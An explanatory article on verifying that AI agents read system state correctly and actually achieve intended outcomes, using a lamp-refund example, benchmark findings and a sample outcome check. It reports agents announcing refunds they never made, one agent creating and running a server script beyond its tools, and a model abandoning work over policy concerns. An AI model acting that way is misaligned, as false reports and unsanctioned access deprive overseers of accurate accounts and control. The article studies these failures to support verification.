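# Verifying that autonomous AI agents read system state correctly and produce the intended outcome in production

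## Executing an action, reading the state and reaching the intended outcome

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Companies now let agents issue refunds, schedule technicians, update customer records and answer IT requests. This work changes a system of record, the database or service whose contents the organisation treats as correct. Verification means confirming that the change is what the responsible person wanted.

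Verifying the outcome takes separate work because what an agent says it did can differ from what it changed. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article for Salesforce's engineering blog, Banerjee describes an agent that tells a customer it has processed a refund. The customer leaves satisfied, but the invoice is still open because the agent never called the refund tool.

### How an agent works, and what it cannot see

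For example, a customer orders a mug for 20 euros and a lamp for 60 euros, then asks for a refund of the lamp. The intended outcome includes the changes the shop wants and everything that must stay the same: one refund of 60 euros to the original card, an order record that shows the lamp as refunded, one confirmation to the customer, and no change to the mug.

An agent works on this request in a loop, starting with an observation, here the customer's message. The model selects the next step and writes a tool call, for example to look up the order, giving the tool's name and arguments. Software around the model runs the call and returns a result, such as the two order lines with their prices. The result joins the run's history as the next observation, and the model selects another step. It may call a refund tool next, then one that updates the order line. The loop usually ends when the model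 writes a closing message and makes no further call.

At no point does the model get the database itself. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, describe the arrangement in a form that later benchmarks adopted. The contents of the database are the state. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the state directly, and only tool calls can read or change it. One turn of the loop then looks like this:

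$$(s_t, a_t) \mapsto (s_{t+1}, o_{t+1})$$

When the system is in state *s* at time *t* and the agent takes action *a*, the system moves to a new state and the agent receives an observation *o*. The agent does not see the state itself. It chooses its next action from the history of earlier observations and actions, as *CoVe* (2026) sets out in its version of the model. This model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *ProgAgent* (2026) traces the idea to work by Åström in 1965.

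In a business system, a very large part of the state is hidden from the agent. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run IT and other internal services. It defines the state as every record in every table, and notes that a realistic company has thousands of tables. In the standard setup, the agent sees only the text that the tool returns, which leaves out any changes that background workflows make in response to its action. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) also counts as hidden what the user really wants, how each tool works inside, and whether the services behind the tools are healthy.

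In the lamp example, the agent does not know whether a colleague has already issued the refund unless it checks. It does not know how the refund tool handles a missing amount unless the tool's description covers that case. If the customer's message is ambiguous, the agent cannot find out what the customer meant by looking in the database.

### Four questions about one refund

"Did it work?" runs several questions together. The lamp refund can go wrong on each of them separately.

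1. Did the agent read the state correctly? The order lookup returns two lines under product codes, and the agent takes the mug's line for the lamp's.
2. Did the action take effect? The agent requests the right refund, but the shop's balance with its payment provider is too low, so no money moves. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, the payment company's own documentation, a card refund then stays pending, and fails if the balance is still short after 45 days.
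3. Was the effect the one intended? The agent leaves the amount out of its refund request. Stripe refunds the full payment unless the request specifies a smaller sum, so the customer gets 80 euros back instead of 60.
4. Is the agent's report true? The agent writes that 60 euros are on their way, and it has never called the refund tool.

When agents work on screens rather than through programming interfaces, a single click can determine whether an action takes effect. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on web page controls, and if a control requires pressing Save or Apply, a selection counts only after the agent has done so.

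Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) show in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that an action can take effect without having the intended effect. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, all 72 database writes that returned success had changed the database. In AgentCE-Bench, the agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. Agents declared 1,074 runs done, but in 393 of those, more than a third, the system held a wrong value that a tool had set as instructed and confirmed with a receipt. These counts come from benchmark runs, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not present them as a rate for live systems.

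Robot experiments also suggest that executing individual actions is a different problem from completing the task. *RUIBench* (2026) added automatic retries for failed actions. The share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but the robots did not complete more tasks.

An agent can report an action it didn't carry out, or fail to report one it did. The first error is the more familiar and is called false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) cites an airline agent that announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) has separate error codes for the two. A shop would notice the second error when a customer wrote in again about a refund that had already been sent. Failing to report success isn't rare either, at least among agents that act in simulated physical spaces. In *Done, But Not Sure*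 (2026), one model met the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept wandering.

### A right outcome from a wrong reading

It is tempting to treat a correct outcome as proof that the agent understood the situation, or a correct understanding as a guarantee of the outcome. Neither inference holds. All four combinations can occur with the same order:

| | Outcome right | Outcome wrong |
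|---|---|---|
| **Reading right** | The agent identifies the lamp, its price and the card, and refunds 60 euros. | The agent identifies all three, but leaves out the amount, and 80 euros go back. |
| **Reading wrong** | The agent believes that the customer paid with a different card. The 60 euros reach the original card anyway, because the provider allows no other destination. | The agent takes the mug for the lamp and refunds 20 euros. |

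A program that compares the final records with the intended outcome will pass the run in the lower left cell, even though the agent misread the state. The money went to the right card only because of a rule set by the payment provider. In a system that lets the caller choose the destination, the same misreading would send the money to the wrong card.

There is little direct evidence for this cell. *Beyond Task Completion* examined 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks on the benchmark's own scoring but a model judge, a second language model that reads the record of the run, flagged a breach of procedure. In two of them, the agent had given the customer wrong data, such as an incorrect fare, that the tool's own output contradicted. Two other flags were the judge's mistakes, so the numbers are too small to estimate a rate, but they do show that an agent can earn full marks despite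 misreporting what a tool returned. In software engineering, *AgentLens* (2026) found that 122 of 1,136 passing runs (10.7%) produced a correct patch by a weak process. That study graded how the agent worked, which is not quite the same as whether it read the state correctly.

An outcome can be correct even if the agent did nothing. If a colleague had already refunded the lamp and confirmed the refund, the records would be correct before the agent started. For this reason, the validators in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) check the platform both before and after the run.

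An agent that reads the state correctly may still not reach the intended outcome. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tested agents on cooperative tasks. The smaller models made nearly perfect decisions on fixed questions when given the correct beliefs, but still did poorly at assigning and completing the work.

An outcome can also be wrong when everything else in the record looks correct. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark of customer-service and sales workflows, includes a run in which the agent checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. The reply to the customer, the list of actions and their order all passed their checks. Only the check on the final state revealed the error, a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems compared in this way, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

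### Why a success code proves little

Many tools send their requests over HTTP, and every final HTTP response carries a three-digit status code. Codes that begin with 2 signal success, and engineers have long built monitoring on them. Under the HTTP standard, however, these codes as a class mean only that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Code 202, "Accepted", means that the server has not finished processing the request and may never act on it. HTTP has no way to send a second status code once the work is done, so someone has to check the outcome later.

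Refunds behave much like this even when the first response is a 200, the standard success code. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five statuses: pending, requires action, succeeded, failed and canceled. If a bank cannot credit the customer, for instance because the account is closed, it returns the money, which can take up to 30 days. A check on the lamp refund five seconds after the call can only establish that the refund exists and has the right amount. Confirming that the customer has been paid requires another check later in the month.

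A service can also return a 200 without answering the agent's request. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes services that return 200 with the text "Service under maintenance" in the body, which agents often take for a valid answer. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports subtler cases on live commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the seniority "vp" and a range of company sizes, but none when the seniority was written "vice_president". When the query used "vp" but had a hyphen instead of a comma in the size range, the service dropped the size filter and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no size range. All of these calls returned 200 with no error.

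When Li and colleagues ran twelve models against services of this kind, the models noticed the failure in 12% of cases. The researchers picked parameters because the documentation did not spell out their accepted values, so the figure is weak evidence about the average tool. Most of the researchers also work for Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls. The four searches show that the code cannot be used to distinguish "nothing matched" from "the server did not understand".

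Even when a server accurately reports that it did what a request asked, the request itself may have been wrong. Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a customer who asks for a new shipping address on account 123. The agent works from a support ticket with a typo in it and updates account 132, and the customer system returns "succeeded". The API had no information about which account the customer meant. The agent read the ticket accurately, but the ticket was already wrong, so checking account 132 again would only confirm that the new address is there.

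A useful check must identify the right account from a source other than the agent's own call. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of invoice 4711, which the business has approved for a change from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, a small program that runs automatically when a record changes, also inserts a notification that nobody approved. Every interface completes normally, and rereading the invoice shows the correct new status. To keep the check independent of the agent, Zhang and colleagues want the business to state the approved changes before execution and a separate interface to the database to supply the evidence of what changed. If the agent provides either one, they argue, it is vouching for itself.

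A false success message also makes an agent more likely to fail in later steps. Pakhomov and colleagues froze runs just after a database write, then varied both the database and the receipt reporting the write's result before a model continued the task. When the write was absent from the database, the model completed 28% of tasks after a receipt that reported success and 45% after one that reported failure. When the write was present, it completed 49% after a success receipt and 38% after a failure receipt. These results support keeping success messages in the agent's history, provided that a separate check has confirmed them.

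### The order of the work

Verification starts before the agent runs, with a statement of the intended outcome that a program can test. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) defines success as a condition on the state after the action, which holds only if every expected effect is present, complete and correct. Software cannot infer that condition from the tool call, so someone who knows the business has to write it down.

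Once the condition is defined, a team can run whole workflows in a test copy of its systems before release, repeating each several times because the same agent may succeed once and fail on the next attempt. In live use, the first checks belong inside the workflow, right after a consequential change and before any later step relies on it. The team then monitors finished runs, treating the agents' own reports and model judges' verdicts as leads to investigate. Checking a sample of those runs against the systems of record lets the team estimate how often live outcomes are wrong. When a check fails, people or software have to stop the workflow, find out what actually changed, repair it and look for the cause, which is often a condition that nobody had written down.

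## How agents misread the state of a system

An agent's picture of a system's state combines what its tools have returned with what the model assumes about everything else. This picture can be wrong because a fact changed after the agent looked it up or because an assumption was never true. Researchers cannot see the picture directly, so they infer it from what the agent does next. The measurements below come from simulations and test copies of business systems. They show that these errors happen and help explain why, but they are weak evidence of how often the errors happen in a live company.

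### Acting on facts that have changed

In many agent tests, the system changes only when the agent acts. A live system also changes when other people use it or deadlines pass. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the software alters the records or withdraws a tool partway through, once a certain condition holds. Before accepting a task, the researchers had a model run a plan that ignored this change, to confirm that the change made the plan fail.

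In one task, the agent has to send insulin from a distribution hub to a clinic. After the vehicle has left, an emergency order shortens the clinic's opening hours, which moves the end of the delivery window from 17:00 to 10:00. The tool that lists opening hours returns the new times. To succeed, the agent has to cancel the first delivery, create a new shipment, assign it to a vehicle with a faster cooling unit and plan a direct route. An agent that relies on the old hours will continue with a delivery that arrives too late.

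The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that acting on outdated facts was a dominant failure. The model keeps to the plan it made before the facts changed and calls the same tools again with similar arguments. In one run, it kept retrying a route that had become blocked.

The researchers also removed the triggers and ran four of the models on the static version. All four did better, and their ranking changed considerably, so a static test is a poor guide to which model will perform well when other people are changing the same records. Extra attempts helped somewhat, but the best model still solved fewer than 50% of tasks when one success in eight attempts was enough.

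Every task contains a disruption, so these scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary work. A single model, Qwen 3.5, generated the tasks, played the customer and judged the tasks that had no solution, although three people reviewed the final set.

### Mistaking the cause of an error

An agent can see that a call failed, but often not why. In STT-Arena, agents mistook a policy lockout for a badly formed parameter, and a missing identifier for a temporary glitch. One agent treated a regulatory restriction as a technical fault and tried to recover accordingly. Retrying can work after a temporary glitch but not against a lockout, so an agent that misdiagnoses the failure takes the wrong steps for the rest of the run.

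Agents also make the opposite mistake and treat a temporary failure as permanent. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 tasks across seven simulated applications, including a shop, a messaging service and a stock-trading system. The test software makes some calls fail, as happens with real services. Some models took a temporary failure for a permanent one and ended the task with a polite explanation. The paper reports this most clearly for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. GPT-5.1 made 2.55 valid calls per task on average and completed 19% of the tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash made 10.23 and completed 55%. GPT-5.1's low number of calls is consistent with giving up early, but doesn't prove it.

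An agent has to guess less when the error message distinguishes "try again later" from "you are not allowed to do this".

### Assuming that the system starts out empty

Before each run, ComplexMCP fills its applications with existing data, such as contacts, old messages and items in a shopping cart. Li and colleagues found that the most widespread failure was "clean-slate" bias, the assumption that the system is empty or in its default condition. In their example, the cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the item the customer wants and checks out without looking in the cart, so the customer pays for both. Every call works as documented, and the agent doesn't misinterpret anything it is shown.

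Running the same task once with an empty cart and once with a full one would expose the assumption. ComplexMCP detects the extra purchase by comparing the final data with the correct result. If *T* is the number of values that have to change, *M* the number that the agent changed correctly, and *M<sub>b</sub>* the number that it changed although they should have stayed the same, then:

$$R_c = \frac{M}{T}, \qquad R_b = \frac{M_b}{T}$$

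A run passes only if its completion rate is 100% and its misbehaving rate is 0%. Gemini 3 Flash made 85.79% of the required changes but passed only 55.31% of the tasks. Three volunteers with experience of language-model agents passed 93.61% using the same tools and instructions. Their misbehaving rate was 0.81%, compared with 4.39% for the model.

The volunteers outperformed Gemini 3 Flash with almost exactly the same number of valid calls, about ten per task, so they probably made better choices about what to check.

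An agent also needs to know that a suitable tool exists. ComplexMCP has more than 300 tools, and listing them all makes the prompt long. When Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the 30 tools whose descriptions best matched the request, its success rate fell to 13.47%. They attribute the drop to tools that a task depends on but the user does not mention. For example, if a customer asks to buy a lamp without mentioning what is already in the cart, a search based on the request may not return the tool that lists the cart's contents.

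### Building on a failure that nobody noticed

A misreading does more damage when later steps depend on it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They sorted the failures into seven categories, one of which covers early errors that grow as the run continues. In their operating-system example, a command fails silently, and the agent counts it as done and issues further commands that depend on it.

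The error in their database example is harder to detect. An early query leaves out the filter that excludes deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the resulting table. The totals will be too high even if every later query is correct.

Agents can misread screens in similar ways. In one web example, a page loads slowly behind a pop-up banner. The agent acts as if it has reached Mark Johnson's profile while the browser still shows someone else's, so it changes the wrong profile.

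An agent can also read the state correctly and later lose that information. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the surrounding software may cut or summarise older messages. In one of the examples, this caused an agent to lose earlier notices about who owned certain files.

It is hard to say how many failures come from misreading, because Wang and colleagues group undetected changes with misunderstood instructions, bad plans and accumulated errors. That group accounts for 72.5% of failures. They identify planning as a major cause, so eliminating every misreading would still leave many failed runs. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A model judge assigned them, and its agreement with one person on 40 runs was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people labelling 40 runs independently reached only 0.61.

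Even a low error rate adds up over a long workflow. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it gets all 30 steps of a workflow right about 55% of the time. In the runs Wang and colleagues measured, success held up fairly well on short tasks, then dropped sharply as the number of chained subtasks grew. On websites, it dropped after very few subtasks.

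### Effects that hidden rules trigger

Checking the state again helps only if the agent knows where to look. In World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when an action triggers changes in places the agent has no reason to inspect. They used a ServiceNow developer instance, a free test copy of the platform, with over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. A business rule runs as soon as a record changes, for example by setting one field based on the value of another. A workflow is a longer process that can affect other tables. In one example, a single update produced 88 logged changes across four tables.

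In the central example, an agent must assign two pieces of company equipment, assets D and E, to user X. A constraint forbids transferring an asset to anyone below its required clearance level, and X's clearance is exactly high enough for both.

1. The agent assigns asset D. This is allowed, and the tool returns a success message.
2. X now holds more than three assets. A workflow responds by lowering X's clearance by one level.
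3. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away any of X's assets that now require too high a level.
4. The agent assigns asset E. X's clearance is no longer high enough, so the assignment breaks the constraint.

The agent has seen only success messages. It read X's clearance correctly at the start, but its first action made that reading out of date.

The benchmark contains 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent must complete work that takes 13 actions on average without breaking a stated constraint. The ten constraints include a limit of three active incidents per person and a ban on publishing flagged articles. In another 50, the model must identify which constraint was broken in a finished sequence of actions and which action broke it. The remaining 134 are prediction tasks. In half of these, the model must predict the database changes that a series of actions will cause,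 and in the other half it must work out which actions caused a given set of changes.

The models' predictions reflected little knowledge of the platform's inner workings. Gupta and colleagues compared the list of changes each model predicted with the list of actual changes, and calculated the share of all listed changes that appeared in both. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 18% and 22%. The models often missed side effects, such as the entries that a new incident adds to a table of performance metrics.

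The models also gave wrong user IDs in some actions, and in 73.5% of those cases they had supplied a username instead of the platform's internal identifier.

### Missing information or poor reasoning?

An agent that breaks a hidden constraint may have lacked the facts or failed to use them. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 work tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only the tools' responses. In the other, it also received an audit log after each action. Each entry gave the table, column, old value and new value, and the log included changes made by workflows. The researchers left out technical system tables to keep the log readable.

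| Model | Task completed: tool responses only | Task completed: with audit logs | Completed without breaking a constraint: tool responses only | Completed without breaking a constraint: with audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

The paper reports that logs raised success up to sevenfold. That figure applies to the last two columns, where GPT-5.1 went from one task in 50 to seven and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from two to 15. Plain completion did not double for any model. The 50 tasks are variations on ten templates, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

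With tool responses alone, Gemini 3 Pro completed 19 of the 50 tasks, but it broke a constraint while completing 16 of those 19. A check limited to the requested change would have missed those violations.

The tasks about finished sequences are a cleaner test because the model has nothing to plan or carry out. GPT-5.1 identified the violation in 4% of cases from tool responses and in 42% with logs. Three other models improved from 4–6% to 24–36%. Missing information therefore caused much of the original failure.

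But accuracy was still below 50%, even with a record of the relevant changes in the prompt. The models did very well when a sequence contained one violation and much worse when it contained several. These longer sequences averaged 109,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 53,000 for the simpler ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of details in so much text, which would mean that adding a long log can make the facts it contains harder to find.

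In the work tasks, agents still could not keep track of the current values of users and incidents as changes piled up. When a workflow reversed something an agent had already done, the agent still counted it as done. No model recognised the tasks that were impossible under the constraints, although the models had been instructed to report such cases. Agents rarely tried to undo a violation. In these cases, the logs often contained evidence that the agent did not use, which suggests poor reasoning.

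The separation is not perfect, because a log arrives only after the action. In the equipment example, that is early enough, because the agent can see the lower clearance before it assigns asset E. But if a single action triggers a violation by itself, the log comes too late, and the scoring counts any violation during the run. To avoid such a violation, the agent would have to know the rule in advance, and the logs do not contain the rules. Some of the remaining failures may therefore still be due to missing information.

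Logs also raised the average cost per task from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1 and from $1.79 to $3.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a live company, detailed logs can be slow to obtain and often require extra access rights, so researchers have looked for ways to manage without them.

### Calculating how likely each hidden state is

One proposal is to make the agent's uncertainty explicit. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, put a separate program next to the language model. The program lists every state the system could be in and gives each a probability, *b(s)*. After each action *a* and observation *o*, it updates the probabilities in two steps:

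$$p(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$$b_{\text{new}}(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, p(s')}{N}$$

*T* is the chance that the action moves the system from state *s* to state *s'*. *Z* is the chance of seeing the observation if the system is now in *s'*. *N* is the sum of the top line over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The first step accounts for what the action may have changed. The second step raises the probability of states that would explain the observation and lowers the probability of the others. The language model then chooses an action based on these probabilities and is not given the history of the run.

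Chattopadhayay and Halder tested this on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning under uncertainty. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening reveals the correct side 85% of the time. Listening costs 1 point, opening the safe door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one reading, opening a door is a bad bet, with an expected result of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. Two readings that agree raise the probability to

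$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and the expected result to about +6.7 points, which is well worth the cost of listening again.

When GPT-4o worked from only the latest reading, it opened a door immediately in all 40 trials and chose the safe one in 32 (80%). The results were the same when it wrote down its beliefs in ordinary language before each action. When it was given the calculated probabilities, it listened an average of 1.45 times before opening a door and chose the safe one in 95% of trials.

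This is a small result. On a harder task, an attack on a simulated network with 64 possible states, the methods' scores were too close to tell which was better. Chattopadhayay and Halder could run only a fraction of the experiment they had planned, and they call their estimates suggestive.

A more serious obstacle for business use is that the program needs a complete list of states and realistic values for *T* and *Z*. Six yes-or-no facts produce 64 states and 30 produce more than a billion, so nobody can list the states of a ServiceNow instance with thousands of tables. The method might suit a narrow question, such as whether a payment went through after the call timed out, if a team can estimate the probabilities from past records.

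### Keeping a ledger of the state

A ledger is easier to apply to a large system because it records only the facts that matter to the current task. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a ledger and tested it on World of Workflows in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. One part holds the current values of the relevant records, with the evidence for each, and another holds rules about side effects, such as "assigning an asset also changes its priority".

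One model proposes an action and predicts what it will change. A second model gathers the facts needed to judge the action, and a program then checks it against company policy. The program can approve the action, block it or require more evidence. After each approved action, a third model updates the ledger from the tool's response.

The section for hidden rules starts empty, and a model fills it by reviewing training runs for changes that did not appear in any tool response. The model suggests a rule that could explain each change, and another model tests the rule by acting in a fresh copy of the system. In one case, the first suggested rule was that the platform automatically raises the cost of assets above $10,000. Tests on assets below that amount disproved this, and the platform turned out to change the cost whenever someone created an asset.

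The table gives the share of test tasks that each model completed without breaking a policy.

| Model | Plain agent | With ledger and policy checks | With learned rules as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

The ledger and policy checks made all four models safer, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro also completed many more tasks safely. GPT-5.6-Terra no longer broke any policies, but its overall completion rate dropped from 55% to 35%. It often abandoned the task when an action raised a policy concern, instead of looking for a permitted alternative.

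Most of the improvement came from the learned rules. When Gao and colleagues removed them from the finished system running on GLM-5.3-Flash, safe completion fell from 75% to 40%. Removing the record of current values reduced it only to 65%, and removing the policy program to 70%. A written record helps an agent remember what it has seen but cannot supply facts it never had, which would also explain why writing down beliefs changed nothing in the Tiger experiment.

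Gao and colleagues compared the learned rules with the platform's actual workflows and found 49 of the 54 fully correct. The other five described the right mechanism but left out some of the conditions. When the rules weren't tested, GLM-5.3-Flash completed just as many tasks but followed the policies in 85% of them instead of 95%.

The gains are likely to be smaller elsewhere. The test set had only about 20 tasks, so one task moves a score by about five points. Because the benchmark has only ten templates, the test tasks probably depended on many of the same hidden rules as the training tasks. Training also used feedback from the benchmark's grader, which a company would have to replace with its own checks. The full system cost two to five times as much to run as the plain agent. If someone edits a workflow after the ledger has recorded a rule for it, the ledger will be wrong until someone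 tests the rule again.

### Whether newer models misread less

Newer models complete more of these tasks, but the scores do not separate misreading from other failures. In ComplexMCP, success rose from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% for Sonnet 4.5, and from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45% for Gemini 3 Pro. The misbehaving rate, which measures unwanted changes, fell from 7.72% to 5.86% between the two Claude models but rose from 4.23% to 7.44% between the two Gemini models. A model that gets further into a task has more chances to change the wrong thing, which may explain part of the increase.

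A newer version can also do worse. In STT-Arena, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 26.29% of the tasks and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 32.16%.

Training aimed at these errors can help a small model. Hui and colleagues took successful runs and had a language model edit them so that the agent diagnosed errors before retrying, looked up the state again after a change and checked the final result. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the edited runs and on further practice tasks, and its score rose from 10.57% to 27.17%.

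The editing contributed little to that score. Before the further practice, a model trained on edited runs scored 25.11%, and one trained on unedited runs scored 23.10%. The edited runs did cut the average number of calls from 32.70 to 15.30. The trained model improved most at recognising impossible tasks, from 10% to 64%. But its training tasks came from the same process as the test, so the skill may not carry over to other systems.

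The most recent comparison comes from World of Workflows. With tool responses alone, Gupta and colleagues' four models completed 2% to 8% of tasks without breaking a constraint. Gao and colleagues' newer models completed 20% to 35% as plain agents. That suggests real progress, although the newer figures come from fewer tasks and a different setup. Without the ledger, the newer models still broke a policy in 25% to 45% of runs.

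## Writing the intended outcome as a check

A program can detect such violations only if it has a precise description of the correct result.

### The four parts of a check

"Please refund the lamp" names one change and leaves out most of what the shop would call a correct result. A complete check covers the changes that must occur, the changes that must not occur, the records that must stay as they were and the steps that company policy requires. Suppose that the shop's policy requires an identity check and a look at the delivery date before any refund, and forbids agents to lift a fraud hold. The check could then look like this:

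```text
CHECK: refund the lamp on order 5512

Before the run
    before  = copy of the orders, refunds, customers and messages tables
    card    = the card that paid for order 5512

After the run
    after   = new copy of the same tables
    changes = every difference between before and after
    events  = audit logs of the shop and the payment provider
    calls   = the tool server's log of the agent's calls

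1. These changes must occur
    exactly 1 new refund: order 5512, lamp, 60.00 euros, to card,
        status "pending" or "succeeded"
    the lamp's order line now says "refunded"
    exactly 1 new message to the customer, confirming 60.00 euros

2. These must not appear in events at any time
    refunds on order 5512 that total more than 60.00 euros
    a refund to any destination other than card
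    removal of a fraud hold

3. Everything else must stay as it was
    any entry in changes that part 1 does not describe is an error,
        unless only the "last updated" time differs

4. Before any refund, calls must contain
    a successful identity check
    a lookup of the delivery date

PASS only if all four parts hold
```

Part 1 accepts "pending", so the shop still needs the later check that the money arrived. Each part detects at least one wrong run that the other three would let through:

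| What the agent did | Parts that fail |
|---|---|
| Confirmed a refund of 60 euros without calling the refund tool | 1 |
| Took the mug for the lamp and refunded 20 euros | 1 and 3 |
| Left out the amount, so that 80 euros went back | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Lifted a fraud hold, refunded 60 euros and restored the hold | 2 |
| Refunded 60 euros and also changed the customer's address | 3 |
| Refunded 60 euros without checking who was asking | 4 |

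Part 2 uses logs of the whole run because comparing the records before and after would miss a change that the agent later reversed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes a related gap in WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on ServiceNow. A flag on the web page recorded that a field had changed, but the flag could disappear, and the run then passed. Storing the flag outside the page fixed this. The audit also found AppWorld checks that did not count records, so a run could make an extra change and still pass. The words "exactly 1" in part 1 prevent this.

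The rule in part 3 follows *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. *Agent-Diff* compares the database before and after each run and lists every record the run added, deleted or updated. The check for each task defines every expected change by a table, field values and a count. The agent fails the task if there is any other difference, unless it affects only fields that the check ignores, such as timestamps.

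This rule covers only the tables in the copy. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their simulated services because they consider notifications irrelevant to the score. A shop would want to know if a customer received two confirmations, so its copy should include messages. Part 3 would also reject a correct run if the platform's own workflows made legitimate changes that part 1 doesn't list, such as deducting loyalty points after a refund. To find these changes, someone can issue one correct refund by hand in a test system, then add the resulting differences to part 1.

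Agents also leave changes in places the request gives no reason to inspect. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, an agent had no tool for reaching certain ServiceNow data on 12 tasks, so it created and ran a script on the server. Checking only the requested values would not reveal the script.

For other workflows, a list of known mistakes is a good starting point. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business cases and compares the final records in each with a correct version. Its retail checks reject duplicate tickets, ineligible refunds and missing compensation records. Its insurance checks reject wrong effective dates and unintended changes in coverage.

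### Who may write the check

The person responsible for the outcome should decide what the check contains. For refunds, that is more likely to be the head of customer service than the engineer who built the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly advises that the people closest to users and product requirements should define success, and says they can use a coding agent to turn their definition into a test.

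The article also suggests that a definition is precise enough when two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run. The agent must also be able to learn every requirement from its instructions. Anthropic cites coding tasks whose tests looked for a script in a location the task description never mentioned, so an agent could follow its instructions and still fail.

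The agent under test must not write the check, because it would build any misreading of its own into the check. An agent that mistook the mug for the lamp would write a check requiring a refund of 20 euros, issue that refund and pass. Vudathala (2026) warns in *Agentic AI Reliability* against giving the agent information that reveals the answer key, so the agent should not be able to see or edit the check.

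A different model can draft the check. Pysklo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro generate tasks together with their checks, and people then reviewed the tasks. The review matters because generated checks often test the wrong thing. Of 135 automatically generated final checks in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), 76 referred only to values that the run had computed. Such a check can confirm that the refund and the message to the customer show the same amount, even if that amount is wrong.

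Generated checks can also be too strict. In an example from *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent wrote a check with a list of permitted tool calls but left out a harmless query of a dispute's history, so the check rejected valid solutions that used the query. The agent acknowledged that it had run out of budget before it could confirm that the check accepted a complete correct run.

### A query that ran without error

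Some agents only answer questions and don't change any records, so the check has to cover how the agent arrived at its answer. *An operating model for enterprise AI agent reliability* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes an agent that calculated how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days. The query ran without error and the figure looked plausible, but the agent had mixed two groups of patients, used an outdated grouping of diagnosis codes and got the start date wrong by a year.

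Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail and why its a context problem* gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same case and focuses on the mixed groups. The user asked about "MA members" with heart failure. MA stands for Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, the traditional public health insurance for older Americans. A person can be enrolled in only one of the two.

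The claims database used the labels "MedicareAdvantage" and "OriginalMedicare" for the two groups, while the enrolment system used "Advantage" and "Traditional". The agent merged the groups under the one label that the systems shared, "Medicare", and wrote a valid query for everyone with that label. The first user reviewed the result and missed the error, which a clinical reviewer noticed days later. Tests of the query's syntax, the data types or the answer's format could not have detected it.

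A check for this question has to spell out terms that the user took for granted:

```text
population: every person counted is in Medicare Advantage
            number of Original Medicare members counted = 0
diagnosis:  the list of heart-failure codes is the current version
period:     the last 12 months, ending on the date of the question
result:     matches an analyst's own calculation from the same data
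```

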